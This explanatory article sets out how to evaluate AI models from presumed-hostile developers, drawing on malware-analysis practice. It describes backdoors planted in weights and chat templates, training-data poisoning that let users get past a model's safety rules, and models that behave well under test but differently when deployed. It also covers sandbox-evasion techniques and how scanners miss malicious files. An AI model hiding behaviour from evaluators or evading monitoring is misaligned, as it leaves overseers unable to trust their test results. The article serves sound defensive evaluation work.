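# Safely evaluating AI models whose developers are presumed hostile

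## Who is presumed hostile, and how a model could harm its evaluator

Evaluating an AI model means giving it tasks and scoring its responses, usually to learn how capable it is or how it behaves. Most evaluators trust the model's developer not to attack them. With some models, they have no good grounds for that trust. The developer may answer to a rival government or be an anonymous account on a file-sharing site, but the evaluator still needs the result.

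Evaluators in that position can presume hostility, which means planning the test as if the developer had built the model to harm whoever runs it. This is a planning assumption, not a finding about any company, just as a hospital laboratory handles every blood sample as though it were infectious without having diagnosed the patient. The evaluator generally cannot tell beforehand which developers are honest, and misplaced trust can do much more harm than spending some time and money on precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

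"Developer" here covers the company, any state that could compel it, and senior staff acting on their own. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, take this last possibility seriously because executives can often override their own firm's security controls. The term also covers whoever last altered the model, who may not be the publisher named on the download page. In a joint report of November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin.

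In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI, the model-testing centre at the standards agency NIST, the job of assessing adversaries' AI systems for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately builds into a model and that stays hidden until a particular input or situation, the trigger, occurs. A month later the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) instructed CAISI to work with national security agencies and assess "potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior". The instruction names no company or model and treats backdoors only as a possibility. Presuming that a developer is hostile likewise means only treating hostility as possible. CAISI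 became CAISSI in 2026, and NIST lists the same task under the new name.

Meanwhile, American businesses already use these models. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the House committees found that they were already widely used across the economy and that much of this use was hard to track. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the three companies the committees singled out: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the Cursor coding platform. They used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Three companies are a small sample, and the committees' chairmen were arguing for restrictions, but the models are attractive because they are cheap and good. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the model, from a Beijing company, was probably the most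 capable open-weight model in the world when it was released in June 2026.

### What the evaluator is running

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *Two Loops* (2026), defines as "the learned parameters determining how models process information". The developer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does well on its training material. Weights stored on a disk do nothing until a program uses them to run the model. In this process, called inference, the program turns a piece of text into numbers, does a great deal of arithmetic with those numbers and the weights, and gets a prediction of the text that should come next.

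An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps. In a test, this software is called the harness. If the task is to repair a faulty program, the harness sends the model a description of the fault and a list of available tools. The model's output then contains a tool call, which is a short text in an agreed format, such as a request to open a file. The harness reads the call, opens the file and sends back the contents. The next tool call may be a request to run a command, and the exchange can continue for many turns. One CAISI test of GLM-5.2's skill at writing software exploits allowed up to 300 turns.

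The harness also keeps a transcript, which the AI company Anthropic defines as the complete record of a trial, including tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. For example, an agent's last message may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Checking the outcome guards against mistakes even with an ordinary model, and an evaluator who presumes the model is hostile can give its account of its own work very little weight.

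The model only produces text. It cannot open a file, contact another computer or wipe a disk unless another program acts on that text, and the evaluator chooses what those programs do. Most published safeguards depend on that choice.

### Files, weights and servers

A hostile developer could harm the evaluator through code in or around the model's files, behaviour trained into the weights, or servers the developer controls.

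The first risk comes from the model's files. A model is downloaded as a set of files, and some file formats can carry code that runs as soon as a machine opens them. Developers also often ship scripts alongside the weights. An attack through these files is ordinary malicious software, and it can succeed before the model produces any output. It endangers the machine, the credentials stored there (passwords, or keys to a cloud account), and whatever those credentials unlock. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the security firm Protect AI had by April 2025 identified over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Suspicious files are not necessarily malicious, so the figure is better evidence of how much there is to check than of how many people are attacking.

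Behaviour trained into the weights is harder to detect than altered code because, as Banerjee and Aarne explain, it leaves no altered line for a security tool to flag. It does harm only when a person or program acts on the model's output. A harness might carry out a tool call that sends credentials or data to an outside address (exfiltration). An engineer might install code in which the model has planted a flaw, which is a form of sabotage (harmful work passed off as ordinary work). An agent with open internet access could also attack a third party from the evaluator's address.

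The weights can also make an evaluation's result misleading without harming any machine. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical coding model whose backdoor needs two conditions at once, one of which does not arise in a laboratory. Such a model would pass its tests because it would behave well during them. They also describe a "secret loyalty", in which a model serves an attacker's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. They think current models lack the abilities this requires but may develop them in the near future.

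When an evaluator does not have the model's weights and queries the developer's servers instead, the developer receives everything in each question. In April 2025, the House select committee called the website and app of the Chinese company DeepSeek a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", CyberScoop reported. That allegation concerned ordinary users' data, but an evaluator's data would travel the same way. The developer could also recognise the evaluator's account and answer from a better-behaved model. Running the model remotely does not protect the evaluator's machine either, because the harness still carries out whatever tool calls the servers return.

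An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's server most obviously gives away the test itself. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between those of two American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a software benchmark that CAISI had written and that had not leaked into training data, the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. A developer that has seen the questions can train on them and close that gap without making the model better at coding. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not present this as a defence, and noted only that tests run through the developer's service might give different results, especially on security. Self-hosting also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights.

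### Hostile developers and other causes of harm

Many harmful behaviours do not come from a hostile developer. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sorts the risks specific to agents into three groups: attacks on a model through the data it encounters in training or use; intentionally placed backdoors; and uncompromised models that misbehave, for instance by pursuing unintended goals. It excludes people's misuse of agents for cyberattacks. These categories are not firm, and in a shorter description of the same request, NIST moved poisoned models into a category of "insecure models" and did not mention intentional backdoors.

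For an evaluator, the main difference is whether the developer can help. If an outsider has poisoned the training data, the developer is a victim, and it has the data, the logs and earlier copies of the weights to compare. The outsider also cannot control whether the poisoned text gets through the developer's filters, which is why Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of poisoning "spray and pray". A hostile developer has no filters to get through, can retrain until the backdoor works, and writes the model's documentation.

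Unintended misbehaviour can be just as destructive, but nobody has planned it. No accomplice is waiting to receive stolen data, and nobody has designed the fault to stay hidden during tests, though a capable model might learn to behave differently when observed. In misuse, the model does what its user asks and harms the user's target.

Finding a backdoor in a model does not show who put it there. In 2025 a pseudonymous security researcher, "Pliny the Liberator", placed text in public code repositories from which the Chinese company DeepSeek drew training data. By Banerjee and Aarne's account, this put a backdoor into DeepSeek's R1 model that let users get past its safety rules. An evaluator who found that backdoor would have been wrong to blame DeepSeek. Banerjee and Aarne also cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of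 up to 13 billion parameters.

A harder case comes from a study by the security firm CrowdStrike, published in November 2025, which suggested that DeepSeek's models were prone to write flawed code when the request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in Beijing, particularly repressed minorities. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that treats Chinese open models as a security threat, leans towards the view that this is intentional. The pattern does look like a trigger, but training a model hard to follow the party line could also have damaged its coding on those subjects by accident, and the flawed code would look the same either way. By the definition above, only the deliberate version is a backdoor. An evaluator deciding whether to run the code can treat it as untrusted without settling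 whether the flaws are deliberate.

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committee's chairmen present this as a warning about Chinese models, and it is fair evidence of what freely available models let criminals do. But it is a case of misuse, in which the model worked for the person running it, whereas an evaluator of a hostile model has to fear that the model will work against them.

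### The "control incident" and its first footnote

In October 2026, US agencies distinguished more sharply between planned and unplanned behaviour. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Its central term is the "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which these agencies now use in place of "AI".) "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to act. Under the first footnote, the acts of a model with an intentional backdoor "would be considered instructed actions", so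 the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

An agent might find a cloud key during a test and send it to an outside address. If the agent came up with this itself, it is a control incident. If the developer trained it to do so months earlier, the agent was following an instruction, and the same act falls outside the definition of a control incident. The evaluator sees identical traffic in both cases and may never learn which it was. An organisation that logged and reported only control incidents could therefore leave out thefts that the developer trained the model to commit, which are what a presumption of hostility exists to catch.

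Stealing a key would still count as a "cybersecurity incident", an older NIST term that the agencies quote in their second footnote. The term covers anything that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority. The agencies identify a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, which may be a computer system or the information on it, so one event can be both.

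The exclusion is reasonable for the guidance's main readers, since a company testing its own model has little reason to suspect itself of planting a backdoor. An evaluator of somebody else's weights can still use much of the advice. Limits on what an agent can reach work whatever the reason for its behaviour. Other advice, such as giving the agent clear written bounds for its task, is less reliable because a developer who plants a backdoor can train the model to ignore those bounds. NIST, NSA and CISA tell readers to expect agents that find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. A hostile developer can also read the same guidance, may know which harness the evaluator uses, and could prepare the model for both before releasing it. Malware analysis is a closer precedent for that problem, because malware writers often expect an analyst to take their work apart.

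## How analysts study malicious software without being infected

Malware is software designed to do harm, such as destroying data, stealing it or giving an outsider control of a computer. Staff who find an unfamiliar program on one of their machines need to know what it does before they can clean up after it. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, a NIST handbook, suggest searching antivirus companies' databases, which often list the files that known malware changes and explain how to remove it. But the newest malware can be missing from those databases for hours or days, and malware tailored to one victim may never appear there, so the staff then have to analyse the program themselves. Someone evaluating a newly released model is in much the same position.

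### From hash to clean snapshot

An analyst usually starts by recording the file's hash, a short number calculated from the file's entire contents. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash. Analysts use the hash as the sample's name, since two people whose files have the same hash can assume they are studying the same program. The hash does not indicate whether the file is harmful.

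The next step is static analysis, which is the safer part of the work because the analyst examines the program without running it. A program file contains instructions for the processor, stored as numbers. A tool called a disassembler turns these numbers into a list of instructions that a trained person can read, such as copying a value, comparing it with another, or jumping to a different instruction if the two match. From this list, the analyst can often find which addresses the program contacts, which files it opens, and under what conditions.

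Malware authors try to make their code slow to analyze. They scramble it (obfuscation), compress it so that the real instructions appear only when the program runs, or arrange the bytes so that a disassembler misreads them. For *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice* (2024), Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues interviewed 24 expert analysts from 15 companies about what gave them the most trouble. Nine named obfuscation and six named code that defeats disassemblers.

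In dynamic analysis, the analyst runs the program and watches it. Souppaya and Scarfone note that this is sometimes much faster and easier than examining an infected machine for traces. The analyst copies the program onto an isolated test machine, turns on the recording tools, runs the program, and notes which processes it starts, which files it changes and which addresses it contacts. The test machine is now infected, so the analyst wipes it and restores a clean copy.

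That last step is easy because the test machine is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. It runs on a physical computer, the host, and a program called a hypervisor keeps the two apart. The analyst saves the virtual machine's state as a snapshot before the test and restores it afterwards. This suits a program that nobody yet understands because, unlike cleaning an infected computer by hand, it doesn't require knowing everything the malware did. Restoring a snapshot cannot, however, bring back data that has already left the laboratory.

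In practice, analysts alternate between reading a program's code and running it. Eight of the analysts whom Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed let a scrambled program run just long enough to unscramble itself. They stop it there with a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and shows what is in its memory, then copy out the unscrambled code and read it.

### Inside the laboratory

Portland State University's *Malware Analysis Lab Setup*, used in a summer 2026 malware course, tells students never to analyse malware on their own machines or any system they care about. The virtual machines used for analysis also need their own network, with no route to the office network or the internet. *Isolated Network Environments*, a set of course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, adds that this network should not connect to the host computer either, and tells students to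 check the isolation before they run anything. This check matters because the settings can be misleading. In VMware, a common virtualisation product, the default "host-only" network blocks outside connections but still links the virtual machines to the host, so the analyst has to switch that link off.

Many analysts build their laboratory around REMnux, a free collection of malware analysis tools that runs on Linux. Its documentation describes a typical setup for Windows malware, which has two virtual machines on an isolated network, one running Windows and the other running REMnux. The analyst infects the Windows machine and uses the REMnux machine to monitor its traffic and simulate the internet. AI agents can now operate many of the REMnux tools, but Zeltser, the project's founder, still expects the analyst to direct the investigation and validate what the agent finds.

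A disconnected machine is safe but not very informative, so the laboratory needs a fake internet. Netresec's *Installing a Fake Internet with INetSim and PolarProxy* explains that network traffic is a central part of what analysts want to see, and that malware may produce little of it if nothing answers. Suppose a program tries to send stolen passwords to a website. It first asks a name server for the site's numerical address. The laboratory's fake name server replies with the address of the REMnux machine, whatever site the program asked for. The program connects to that address, a fake web server accepts the connection, and the passwords are recorded in the analyst's log instead of reaching the attacker. REMnux's *Services* lists tools for each part of this setup, including a fake mail server and a script that accepts connections meant for any address.

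INetSim, one of the best known of these tools, imitates web, mail, file-transfer, chat and other services in one package. Sikorski and Honig (2012) call it the best free tool for the purpose in *Practical Malware Analysis*, a standard textbook. They suggest that analysts whose own computer runs Windows put it on a second virtual machine, on the same virtual network as the infected one. Some malware checks the date with a time server and acts only on certain days. INetSim can therefore give every service a false clock, as Help Net Security's *Analyze the network behavior of unknown malware samples* describes. An example in Ubuntu's *inetsim* manual page moves the clock a day ahead after 60 seconds.

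Many attacks come in stages, with a small first program that fetches the next one from the attacker's server. A fake internet can return only what the analyst has put into it, so it can't supply a later stage that the analyst has never seen. An analyst who wants those stages has to give up some isolation. One analyst interviewed said that getting them means somehow convincing the attacker to send them, which might take four days rather than four minutes.

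The recording tools should sit outside the machine under test wherever possible. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend keeping the host uninfected and monitoring the virtual machine from there. As they note about computers that are already infected, malware may have disabled or altered the security tools on the machine, so a report of no malicious activity is weak evidence that there was none. They advise starting those computers from write-protected media or connecting the disk to a separate, trusted workstation. Yong Wong and colleagues describe two research systems that record from outside. Ether's analysis engine sits entirely outside the infected operating system, and LO-PHI uses physical sensors to capture a machine's memory and disk activity.

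### Malware that stays dormant

Running a program shows only what it did on that occasion. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (Afianian, Niksefat and colleagues, 2018) attributes most evasion to this limit and to a shortage of time. The security company McAfee received more than 600,000 new samples a day in 2018. To handle such volumes, automated systems run each sample briefly in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code, and report it as clean if it does nothing harmful before the session ends.

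Some malware checks for signs of a laboratory. Virtual machines have device names and timing quirks that ordinary computers lack, and nobody moves the mouse in an automated sandbox. MITRE ATT&CK's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, gives 27 examples of malware, hacking groups and campaigns that have used such techniques. RedLine Stealer stops if it cannot reach its control server, so it may not run on a simulated internet that can't reproduce the server's replies. Raspberry Robin carries a real second stage and a fake one, and delivers the real one only if it finds no virtual machine. An analyst who sees the fake stage may report it and look no further.

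Other malware activates only on a particular target or at a particular time, whether or not it is running in a laboratory. Stuxnet stayed dormant unless it found a specific industrial control system, so even a perfect imitation of an office computer would not have activated it. MyDoom launched its attacks on particular dates. Mini Shai-Hulud, a recent addition to MITRE's entry, can wipe a victim's data, but even on a machine that matches its intended target it does so only one time in six, at random. If each run is an independent draw, the chance of missing the wiping *n* times in a row is (5/6)ⁿ, so an analyst with exactly the right set-up would need 17 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

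If malware can detect that it is in a laboratory, analysts can make the laboratory more realistic. Sixteen of the 24 analysts interviewed said they would move an evasive sample to a different system or alter the one they had. Nine of the 16 use sandboxes that resist evasion, or a physical machine with nothing virtual to detect. One described changing the user name to see what happened. Another method is to run the sample in several environments at once and treat any difference in behaviour as suspicious.

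Making a sandbox more realistic also has side effects. Some sandboxes speed up the clock to catch malware that stays inactive until the test ends, but Afianian and colleagues report that certain samples then did nothing because they were waiting for a person to act within a set period. MITRE considers this kind of evasion hard to prevent because it relies on ordinary system features.

Only two of the 24 analysts named sandbox evasion as their hardest problem, because they can get round it without making the sandbox realistic. Fifteen of them use some version of the same procedure. They run the program until it stops, find that point in the disassembled code, and work out which comparison made it stop. Then they run it again in a debugger, pause just before the comparison, change the value in memory so that the program carries on, and repeat this at the next check. This works whatever the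 program checks for, because the condition is written in its code and the analyst can satisfy it artificially.

This is expert work, and the interviews covered only experts, so the result is weak evidence about the automated systems that have to handle most samples. Afianian and colleagues want to automate the idea by having software find and follow every branch of a program. They consider this the most promising general way to counter evasion, but in 2018 it still needed too much computing power to be efficient.

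### A model compared with a program

Isolation works for a model much as it does for malware. A command that the harness runs for the model behaves like any other program, so an isolated network keeps it from reaching the outside and a fake name server answers its lookups. The false clock may work even better on a model than on malware, because a model has no clock of its own and gets the date only from the text it receives. The evaluator can therefore choose the date, provided the prompt, the file timestamps and the simulated services all agree.

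Hashes are useful for evaluating AI models too, because they tie a test result to one exact set of weights. If the developer later replaces the files under the same name, anyone can see that the result came from a different model.

Restoring a snapshot involves both the model and the sandbox where the harness carries out tool calls. Ordinary inference does not alter the weights, so each run can start with an identical model without extra work. The sandbox does change, because an agent may install software there or leave notes in a file that a later run could read and act on. Restoring the sandbox after every run stops such changes from carrying over. As with malware, a snapshot cannot undo anything that has left the laboratory, and with a model this includes code an engineer has copied out because it looked useful.

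Recording from outside the sandbox matters here too, because an agent that can run commands may be able to edit any log kept inside it. The evaluator of a model has an advantage over the malware analyst, because every request the model makes passes through the evaluator's own harness before anything happens. But a request to run a script doesn't reveal everything the script will do, so the evaluator also needs records from the host and the network.

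Disassembly does not expose hidden behaviour in AI models as it can in malware. An analyst can read every instruction in the inference program, but the instructions describe only how to multiply and add the weights, and they would be the same for a harmless model and a backdoored one of the same design. Any difference is in the weights, which may be hundreds of billions of numbers, none meaningful on its own. The weights contain no explicit comparison that checks for a trigger, and no single value that an analyst could change to make the hidden behaviour appear.

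Like model weights, some malware can't be fully read. Afianian and colleagues describe programs that encrypt their harmful part with a key taken from the intended victim's machine, such as a hardware serial number. An analyst who reads the code can't tell what the encrypted part does, but can see that something is hidden. Reading a model's weights doesn't reveal even that. Model evaluators therefore can't read the code as experts do to handle dormant malware, and have to rely more on running the model, the method that dormancy defeats. Researchers have ways of searching weights for backdoors, but none of them produces a listing that a person can read and check.

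A model's trigger can also be harder to identify than a program's. A program usually responds to something exact, such as a date, a file name or a command from the network, while a model can respond to what a text means. The politically sensitive subjects in CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek are an example. A request can mention them in any language and in many different ways, so an evaluator cannot test every possible wording as they could test every date in a calendar.

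This also changes what makes a laboratory realistic. Hardware details affect a model only if a tool call reports them. Everything else it receives is text, so it is more likely to recognise a laboratory from an implausible task, placeholder names or an empty mailbox. Moving the test to a physical machine will not remove those signs.

A model's output also varies from run to run. The inference program usually picks each piece of text at random, favouring likelier pieces, so the same prompt can lead to different tool calls. An analyst can restore a snapshot and watch most malware do the same thing again, but a model restored to the same starting point may act differently. This makes the recording of the original run more valuable, because it may be the only evidence of the behaviour that the evaluator ever gets. Rare behaviour also takes many more runs to find. By the calculation used above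 for Mini Shai-Hulud, an action that a model takes once in 1,000 runs needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of appearing at all. That assumes the prompt can trigger the action. If it can't, extra runs may never reveal it.

Those runs are expensive. According to the REMnux documentation, most people find 4 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk enough for its virtual machine, which an ordinary laptop can provide. A model with 700 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes. A model that size normally runs on GPUs, specialised processors that do many calculations at once, and holding the weights alone takes nine GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few evaluators can afford to treat such a machine as disposable, and many rent it from a company whose staff and other customers they also have to consider.

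Evaluators can run the model on expensive GPU servers that they keep using, and run its commands in cheap virtual machines that they discard. This keeps the commands off the GPU servers but does not protect those servers from malicious code in the model's own files. Analysts can apply their whole routine, including disassembly, to that code.

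## Receiving and loading the model's files

A downloaded language model is usually a folder of files, and the weights take up nearly all of its space. A configuration file lists settings, such as the number of layers, that the loading software uses to build the model. A tokenizer holds the rules for cutting text into numbered pieces. A chat template turns a conversation into the single string of text the model expects, with markers to separate the user's messages from the system's instructions. Some developers also include their own Python programs. GGUF, a common format for compressed models, packs the weights, tokenizer, settings and template into one file.

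The developer's Python files can run code, and so can the weights if the developer saved them in certain formats. Configuration and tokenizer files are normally plain data, but a setting can name code for the loading software to run. The chat template is easier to overlook. It is a small program that runs every time someone sends the model a message, as Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*.

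Fogel and colleagues altered the templates of 18 models to add hidden instructions to the model's input whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The trigger cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, and the models performed as before without it. The weights were unchanged, and the altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans. The attacker in this study is a third party who repackages someone else's model, so comparing the template with the original would expose the change. That comparison is useless when the original developer is the attacker. An evaluator can still read the template, unlike the weights, but could easily miss a few added lines among hundreds.

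### Pickle and safetensors

PyTorch, the main software for building models, uses pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out one by one. Most of the instructions create something simple, such as a number or a list. Others tell Python to find a function by name and call it. Honest developers need this because a complicated object may have to call a function to restore itself, for instance to read its weights from a second file. But whoever writes the file chooses the function, and can choose one that runs commands on the computer. The commands run while the file is still loading, with all the permissions of the program that opened it. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) stresses that this is part of pickle's design rather than a bug that an update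 could fix.

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file starts with the name, dimensions and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, which the loading software copies into memory. The format has no instruction that the file's author could use to call a function. It also has no place for the model's design, which has to come from somewhere else. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, point out that sharing only the weights therefore moves the problem of trust to the code that describes the design.

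*PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou and colleagues, 2025) found that about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained a pickle file in March 2025. Large language models are an encouraging exception, since the developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all released them as safetensors. People who adapt these models sometimes add a pickle file that records their training settings, but an evaluator can run the model without opening that file.

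For models that exist only as pickles, PyTorch has a "weights-only" loader, which refuses to call any function outside a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues tried it on 336 models. It stopped all 84 malicious ones, but it also refused 95 of the 252 harmless ones. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, recommends both this loader and safe formats in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), and says such methods rarely have significant downsides. That is fair for models already in safetensors but optimistic for the rest. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun also got malicious files past the loader in *ShadowPickle* (2026).

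### The developer's own code

A model with an unusual design needs code that describes how to use its weights. If the standard loading library, Hugging Face's transformers, doesn't contain that code, the developer can put it in the repository as Python files. The library runs them only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. DeepSeek-R1's repository, for example, includes a Python file that defines the model's configuration. With the setting on, this file runs on the user's machine with the same privileges as any other program the user starts. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) read over 600 developer discussions for *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* and found that many users thought the setting only allowed the library to load metadata.

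With the setting off, a model that depends on this code won't load. The evaluator must either wait for the library's maintainers to add support for the model's design or write the missing code independently. Both take time, and a mistake in the rewritten code could make the model score worse than it should. Some benchmark organisers forbid the setting anyway, so developers who want to enter have to find a way to load their models without it.

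Only 1.74% of Hugging Face's 2.1 million repositories contain such code, but evaluators probably encounter it more often than that. Nearly two-thirds of the repositories that contain it are for text generation, and their number jumped around major releases such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4.

An evaluator who needs the code can read it before running it. Automated tools are of limited help. Siddiq and colleagues ran several on the Python files that can execute during loading, and most of the warnings from one widely used checker were about minor careless mistakes. A tool that matches malware patterns mostly flagged unusual file types or checks for virtual machines. Scanners built for model files found nothing in this code, because they mainly inspect the saved model. A clean scan result on a download page is therefore weak evidence that the Python files alongside the weights are safe.

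In May 2026 attackers exploited users' willingness to run such files. They copied the description of an OpenAI model almost word for word into a repository with a similar name, and added a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows machines. Storing the weights safely would not have protected anyone who ran the script. HiddenLayer, a security company, identified the malware in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), but by then the repository had been downloaded over 200,000 times. According to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*, the repository reached the top of the site's trending list within 18 hours, and most of its 667 "likes" came from automated accounts.

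### Malicious models and what scanners miss

Outright malware seems to be rare among shared models. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports on a test that ran 145,000 models uploaded to three sites in spring 2026 and recorded their requests to the operating system. The test found 41 malicious models, all from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the 105,000 models from that site. The paper describes two of them as real-world malware. One gave an outsider a command line on the victim's machine and went undetected for three days, during which 108 people or programs downloaded it. The other collected information about the machine and sent it out.

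Much larger figures are counts of alerts. War on the Rocks reported 352,000 suspicious files, but Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) describes them as "unsafe/suspicious issues", and one model can have several. Many alerts are also false. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the files flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face are flagged wrongly, because scanners flag functions that harmless models also use.

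Most scanners search a file for functions on a list of dangerous ones. The table compares four scanners on three collections. Ali and Case produced the results for their own 41 models and for 336 collected by Kellas and colleagues. Ohayon and colleagues tested 79 malicious and 648 harmless files from Hugging Face.

| Scanner | Ali and Case's 41 models: caught | Kellas and colleagues' 336 models: caught / false alarms | Ohayon and colleagues' 727 files: caught / false alarms |
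|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 89% / 6% | 100% / 100% |
| PickleScan | 56% | 94% / 6% | 97% / 100% |
| Fickling | 80% | 2% / 100% | 57% / 14% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | 98% / 36% | not tested |

Two of the scanners flagged every harmless file in the last column, so they cannot distinguish harmless files from malicious ones. The results also depend heavily on how researchers run the tools. When Ohayon and colleagues ran Fickling on the collection from Kellas and colleagues, it caught 88% of the malicious models, compared with 2% in Ali and Case's test. The two teams used different versions, and Ohayon and colleagues recorded files that a scanner could not process as a separate result. These differences may explain part of the gap. The first column includes only models that Ali and Case's own tool had caught, so it leaves out any that all the tools missed.

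Scanners probably do worse against a hostile developer than any of these figures suggest. Most of the tools are free, so a developer can test a file against them before publishing it. Pradhan and colleagues designed files to get past ten scanners, and their best method succeeded 63% of the time. In a less deliberate failure, Hugging Face's scanner missed two malicious models in early 2025, which the site removed after the security firm ReversingLabs reported them. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* attributes this partly to differences in how the scanner and Python read damaged files.

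### Flaws in loading and serving software

A safe format protects the evaluator only if the software that reads it is sound. Digregorio and colleagues describe a flaw in Keras, a popular library for building models, that was disclosed in 2025 as CVE-2025-1550. It let a file in Keras's own supposedly safe format run code as it loaded, even in safe mode, because the library didn't adequately check which components the file told it to create. Protect AI added a rule for the flaw to its scanner on Hugging Face, but other scanners on the site still missed examples weeks later. Installing a corrected version fixes a flaw like this, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises keeping an inventory of every software component so that known flaws get patched.

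Serving software, which keeps a model running and answers requests to it, can have similar flaws. llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models, had one (CVE-2024-34359). The package processed chat templates without confining them, so a malicious template could run any code on the server. Running templates in a sandbox that only lets them handle text fixes this flaw. Fogel and colleagues' hidden instructions still work on a patched server, because templates are meant to add text to the model's input.

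Some attacks use a library's normal functions, so there is no bug to fix. TensorFlow, another model-building library, has functions that harmless models use to read and write files. Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs To Create Malicious AI Models*, warn that malicious models can misuse such functions and that scanners on the sharing sites miss some of this misuse. Blocking the functions would break harmless models, so the evaluator has to limit what the functions can access.

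### An intake procedure

The Australian Signals Directorate and seven foreign agencies, including the US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, jointly released guidance that covers most of the steps for receiving an untrusted model. The guidance presents the safeguards as separate measures, but some have to come before others.

The evaluator first fixes the version of the files. Files on a sharing site can change after someone has checked them, and a loading library may fetch the new ones automatically. Siddiq and colleagues recommend pinning the revision, which means naming one exact version of the repository for the library to use. This matters most for the developer's Python files, since the developer could later replace a harmless script with a harmful one.

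The next step is to record the files' hashes. The Directorate recommends using checksums, which are hashes used to detect changes, or digital signatures to confirm that files match what the publisher released. The record should cover the template, configuration and Python files as well as the weights, because a change to any of them can alter what the evaluator is testing.

The files then go into quarantine, a storage area where no program opens them. This follows from the Directorate's advice to validate models at the point of retrieval and to treat everything from the web as untrusted. Quarantine requires downloading the model as plain files, because the usual loading command both downloads and opens a model.

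The evaluator scans the quarantined files for malware, as the Directorate also recommends. Hugging Face scans public repositories, according to its *Hub documentation*, but Siddiq and colleagues found no comparable automated scanning on the four other sites they studied, including China's ModelScope. The evaluator examines any file that triggers an alert and completes the remaining steps even if the scan finds nothing.

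If the weights are in pickle, the evaluator converts them to a format that cannot run code, as the Directorate advises. Converting them means opening the pickle, which needs the same isolation as loading the model. The evaluator also hashes the new file and records the hash beside the original file's. Kellas and colleagues found that people who convert a model often keep the pickle in the same repository, where someone can still load it by mistake. A model that arrives as safetensors needs no conversion.

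The evaluator should first load the model on an isolated machine that holds no credentials or other data worth stealing. Ali and Case note that sandboxing is the usual recommendation for untrusted models, and the Directorate advises giving software only the privileges it needs. The evaluator should also send the model a test input, since some malicious code runs only when the model produces output. Ali and Case loaded and tested models this way while recording their activity, and caught 47 of the 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues had collected. Of the 37 they missed, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, mostly because they were demonstrations that only printed a message. Nine others needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. Ali and Case caught five of those nine after installing the missing packages, so an uneventful first load may only mean that the machine lacked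 something the malicious code needed.

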